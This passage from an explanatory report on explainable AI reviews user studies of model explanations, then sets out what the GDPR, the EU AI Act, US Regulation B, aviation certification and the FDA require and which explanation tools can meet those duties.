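Presentation may matter more than these broad categories. The highlighted and written paths through the maze belong to the same category but had different effects. In the radiology trial, doctors who received the list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from considering others. However, GPT-4 was wrong about more cases in that format, so the groups did not see exactly the same errors.

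### People affected by the decision

Unlike the clerk, a refused applicant doesn't choose whether to accept the model's output. The applicant needs the explanation to correct a mistake, contest the refusal or do better next time. A suitable trial would measure how many applicants find an error in their records, or how many succeed when they reapply. Trials with doctors and clerks don't measure either.

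Patients who read their own scan reports are a closer comparison. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* tested people without medical training. When both the reader's first judgement and the AI's prediction were wrong, the explanation moved readers towards the right answer, a benefit that most of the other trials did not find. The researchers think the explanations prompted people to reconsider their own judgement. An applicant who sees that the bank has recorded the wrong income might do the same, but the study did not test such decisions.

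### Developers looking for faults

Developers can use explanations to look for a pattern across many cases, form a suspicion and test it, because they don't have to decide about one case at a time. A tool whose explanations are often wrong can still be useful to them if it occasionally points to a real fault and the false leads don't take too long to check.

The 2016 paper that introduced LIME contains an early test. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students suggested that the classifier might be using snow, and 10 trusted it. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The result is encouraging, but snow is easy to recognise in a highlighted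 image, and the study had no control group to show how many students would have noticed it by looking for longer.

Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the weight-scrambling test for heat maps, got a less favourable result in 2020. Participants in their study failed to identify defective models from feature scores and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right.

Explanations of language models have helped in individual cases. For example, an autoencoder feature for question marks exposed a flaw in Google DeepMind's training data. In AuditBench, tools that read or change activations had mixed results, but the investigator was a language model, so the results don't show how much these tools would help a human developer.

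## What do laws and safety certification require, and can the tools supply it?

Software can produce some of what the law requires, mainly the features that led to a decision and the changes that would have reversed it. None of the rules below requires a mathematical proof or a particular explanation tool. Several require information that no analysis of a model can provide, such as the part a bank's staff played in refusing a loan.

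### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its rules on automated decisions apply when a company makes a decision solely by automated processing and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this includes a right to have a particular decision explained. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

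A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that, according to the Austrian court, showed very good credit, so the explanation she received was easy to read but contradicted the decision.

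To check the calculation, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's. The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. The agency has to do this even if its system is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough to meet this duty. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

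Counterfactual tools compute almost exactly what is required, which is how different data would have changed the decision. A logic-based contrastive explanation identifies which data would have to differ. SHAP scores fit less well because they do not show whether changing a feature would have changed the decision. A justification that a language model writes after the decision is the riskiest choice, since it may not describe the procedure "actually applied".

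A company cannot avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This arrangement suits tools that need the whole model, because an authority that obtained the model could run a solver on it and compare the result with what the company had told the person.

The restriction to "solely" automated decisions does not exclude every case in which a person makes the final decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose clerks nearly always follow the score may therefore still owe an explanation.

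### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has further rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system must make it transparent enough for the deployer (here, the bank) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its technical ability to supply information that explains its output. "Where applicable" seems to leave providers free to sell a system with no such ability. A verifier's proof could support a claim about robustness in these instructions, if the provider also stated the range of inputs it covered.

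Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

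The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 probably matters most where a clerk makes a real decision with a model's help, because the GDPR right may not apply there.

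The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and gives no date. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, so an applicant might argue that the right to an explanation already applies. A bank could reply that this right cannot apply before the high-risk rules that Article 86 refers to.

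### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender must state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

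The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) said that lenders using AI must not pick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form if it does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its published interpretation but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rules.

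Lenders that use SHAP can turn its scores into reasons for a refusal. The software scores each feature, keeps the features that counted towards refusal, and ranks them. It then looks up a standard phrase for each, such as "too many recent applications for credit", and prints up to four.

Each step involves a choice. Suppose three features describe card balances and each has a score of −0.1, while a recent default has a score of −0.2. If the lender ranks the features separately, the default comes first. If it combines the three balance features into one reason, that reason totals −0.3 and comes first instead. The choice of method also matters when features are correlated. A method that is "true to the data" can give a score to a company pension that the model never uses, because the pension is correlated with a feature the model does use. A lender that cited the pension would be naming a factor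 it had not considered.

The choice of comparison group is built into the commentary, which accepts two methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other uses the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60 and the applicant scored 45:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
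|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| Debts | 15 | 26 | 17 |
| Age of accounts | 20 | 17 | 26 |

The applicant's largest shortfalls are on debts (11 points) and repayment history (8) under the first method, and on repayment history (15) and the age of the accounts (6) under the second. The commentary therefore allows a lender that states two reasons to send either of these lists.

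For a model that simply adds up points, these shortfalls are SHAP scores with the sign reversed, calculated against two different comparison groups. US rules therefore already accept that the stated reasons depend on the comparison group. Most machine-learning models don't give each factor its own points, so the approved methods can't be used on them, and SHAP is a natural extension of those methods. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but this is hard to show when the approved methods can't produce results for comparison.

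### Two correct lists for one applicant

A decision can have more than one exact explanation, so exactness alone does not determine which reasons to give. The loan model requires a steady income and either a clean record or a guarantor. Applicant D has no steady income, a past default and no guarantor. The refusal has two abductive explanations: the lack of a steady income, and the past default combined with the lack of a guarantor. Each is enough by itself to guarantee a refusal.

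Both lists are true of the model, but each leaves out something D needs to know. If the bank sends the first list, D may find a steady job, reapply and be refused again because of the default. If it sends the second, D may find a guarantor, reapply and be refused again because of the missing income.

Regulation B does not settle which list is right. It forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it is unclear whether the default is a principal reason when the missing income alone was enough to refuse the loan. The commentary also requires a lender to disclose any factor that triggers automatic denial. That might favour the first list, but the commentary's examples are rules that lenders set, not patterns in a trained model.

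The approach the Court of Justice suggested works better for D. A contrastive explanation shows that D would have been approved with both a steady income and a guarantor. A steady income and a clean record would also have worked, but D cannot undo a past default. If several changes would work, the judgment does not specify which the company has to report.

SHAP would include all three factors. With all eight possible applicants as the background, D's scores are −5/24 for income and −1/12 each for the default and the missing guarantor. These scores don't show D that a guarantor would make up for the default.

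A bank can test any list with one query, by changing every factor on it to a favourable value and running the model again. For D, both abductive explanations fail this test and the contrastive explanation passes. Neither Regulation B nor the Court's judgment requires the test, but it would let the bank catch a list that could lead D to a second refusal before sending it. A bank that chose one method in advance and used it for everyone would also find it harder to pick the least embarrassing list for a particular applicant.

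### Certifying machine learning for aircraft

Aviation regulators ask for evidence about a system before it enters service, which is closer to what a verifier provides. Existing standards assume that people designed the software and can trace its source code to requirements. Neural networks do not fit that assumption, so a joint committee of two standards bodies is preparing a new standard. The committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that people cannot directly understand a trained model's design or trace its details to what the aircraft needs.

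The draft's first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The draft covers nothing above level C, so it excludes the two levels where a proof would be most useful. It does treat the model and the data processing needed to run it as a single unit, which addresses some of the failures that arise between a model and its system.

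The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That suggests the evidence would be mostly statistical, and the presentation does not mention formal methods. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but had about 1,800 comments to work through after its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

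In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain, including robustness tests. It also asks for explanations that are "fit for the safety and operational context", but does not specify what kind. A marker on a display may be enough for a pilot with seconds to react to a traffic warning, whereas a list of pixel scores would be useless.

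EASA has looked at formal methods more closely than the other regulators discussed here. In 2023, it published a report with Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, on how these methods could support certification. The report's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part, much like the networks Collins contributed to the verification competition. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that although EASA has set objectives, no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

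A manufacturer that relied on a verifier might also have to qualify it, which means showing that the tool is dependable enough for the job. Aviation rules already require this for ordinary software tools whose output nobody checks. EASA proposes a similar rule for AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. By the same principle, if a verifier produces certificates, the manufacturer could qualify the small program that checks them instead of the large one that finds them.

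Binding rules for aviation are still some way off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to implement the part of the AI Act that contains Article 13. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March, EASA has yet to respond to them, and a second proposal for particular areas of aviation will follow.

The product closest to approval appears to be PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that warns pilots of other aircraft. AIN (2025) reported in June that the company was seeking level C certification from EASA and its US counterpart, had passed two of four audits, and expected to finish by the end of the year. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the head of EASA's AI programme expected that a traffic-detection system could be certified early in 2026. By early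 October 2026, neither agency appeared to have announced an approval. We would learn little about verifiers even from an approval, because nobody has a formula for "another aircraft is visible in this picture" and most of the evidence would have to come from tests.

### The US regulator of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages developers to explain their models but does not make this a general condition of approval. In 2024, it published a set of principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, with the Canadian and British regulators. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. Developers can therefore use an opaque model and still follow the principles if they clearly report how well the device works and for which patients.

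An explanation can matter more in deciding whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from the FDA's device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, and adding a heat map to explain its output does not exempt it.

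This condition assumes that clinicians who can review a recommendation will catch its errors. The trial with radiologists and GPT-4 gives reason to doubt that. An explanation must also be faithful to count as the basis for a recommendation.

### Duties that software cannot discharge

Most of these duties combine a question about the model with a question about the organisation that uses it:

| Duty | Tools that can help | What people have to supply |
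|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain the procedure actually applied | Counterfactual tools, contrastive explanations | Where the data came from and how the company used the result |
| AI Act, Article 13: inform the deployer | Verifiers, test suites | The intended use and the conditions in which the system is unsuitable |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Counterfactual tools, for the model's part | The procedure, and the reasons of anyone who made the final decision |
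| Regulation B: give the principal reasons for refusal | Feature scores, checked with further queries | The comparison group, the wording, and any reasons of the lender's staff |
| Aviation: show safe performance in a declared domain | Verifiers for some properties, tests for most | The requirements, the choice of data, and monitoring in service |

A tool cannot reconstruct a person's reasons by analysing the model. Suppose the model approves a loan applicant, but a clerk refuses the loan because a payslip looks forged. A logic-based explainer would correctly show why the model approved the applicant, but the applicant needs to know why the loan was refused. The bank can give that reason only if the clerk wrote it down.

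If the clerk accepts the model's refusals, the reasons come from the model, but Article 86 still requires the bank to describe the system's role. A statement that "a member of staff made the final decision" would be accurate but misleading if staff overruled the model in only 2 of the last 1,000 cases. The bank can get that figure from its decision records without an explanation tool.
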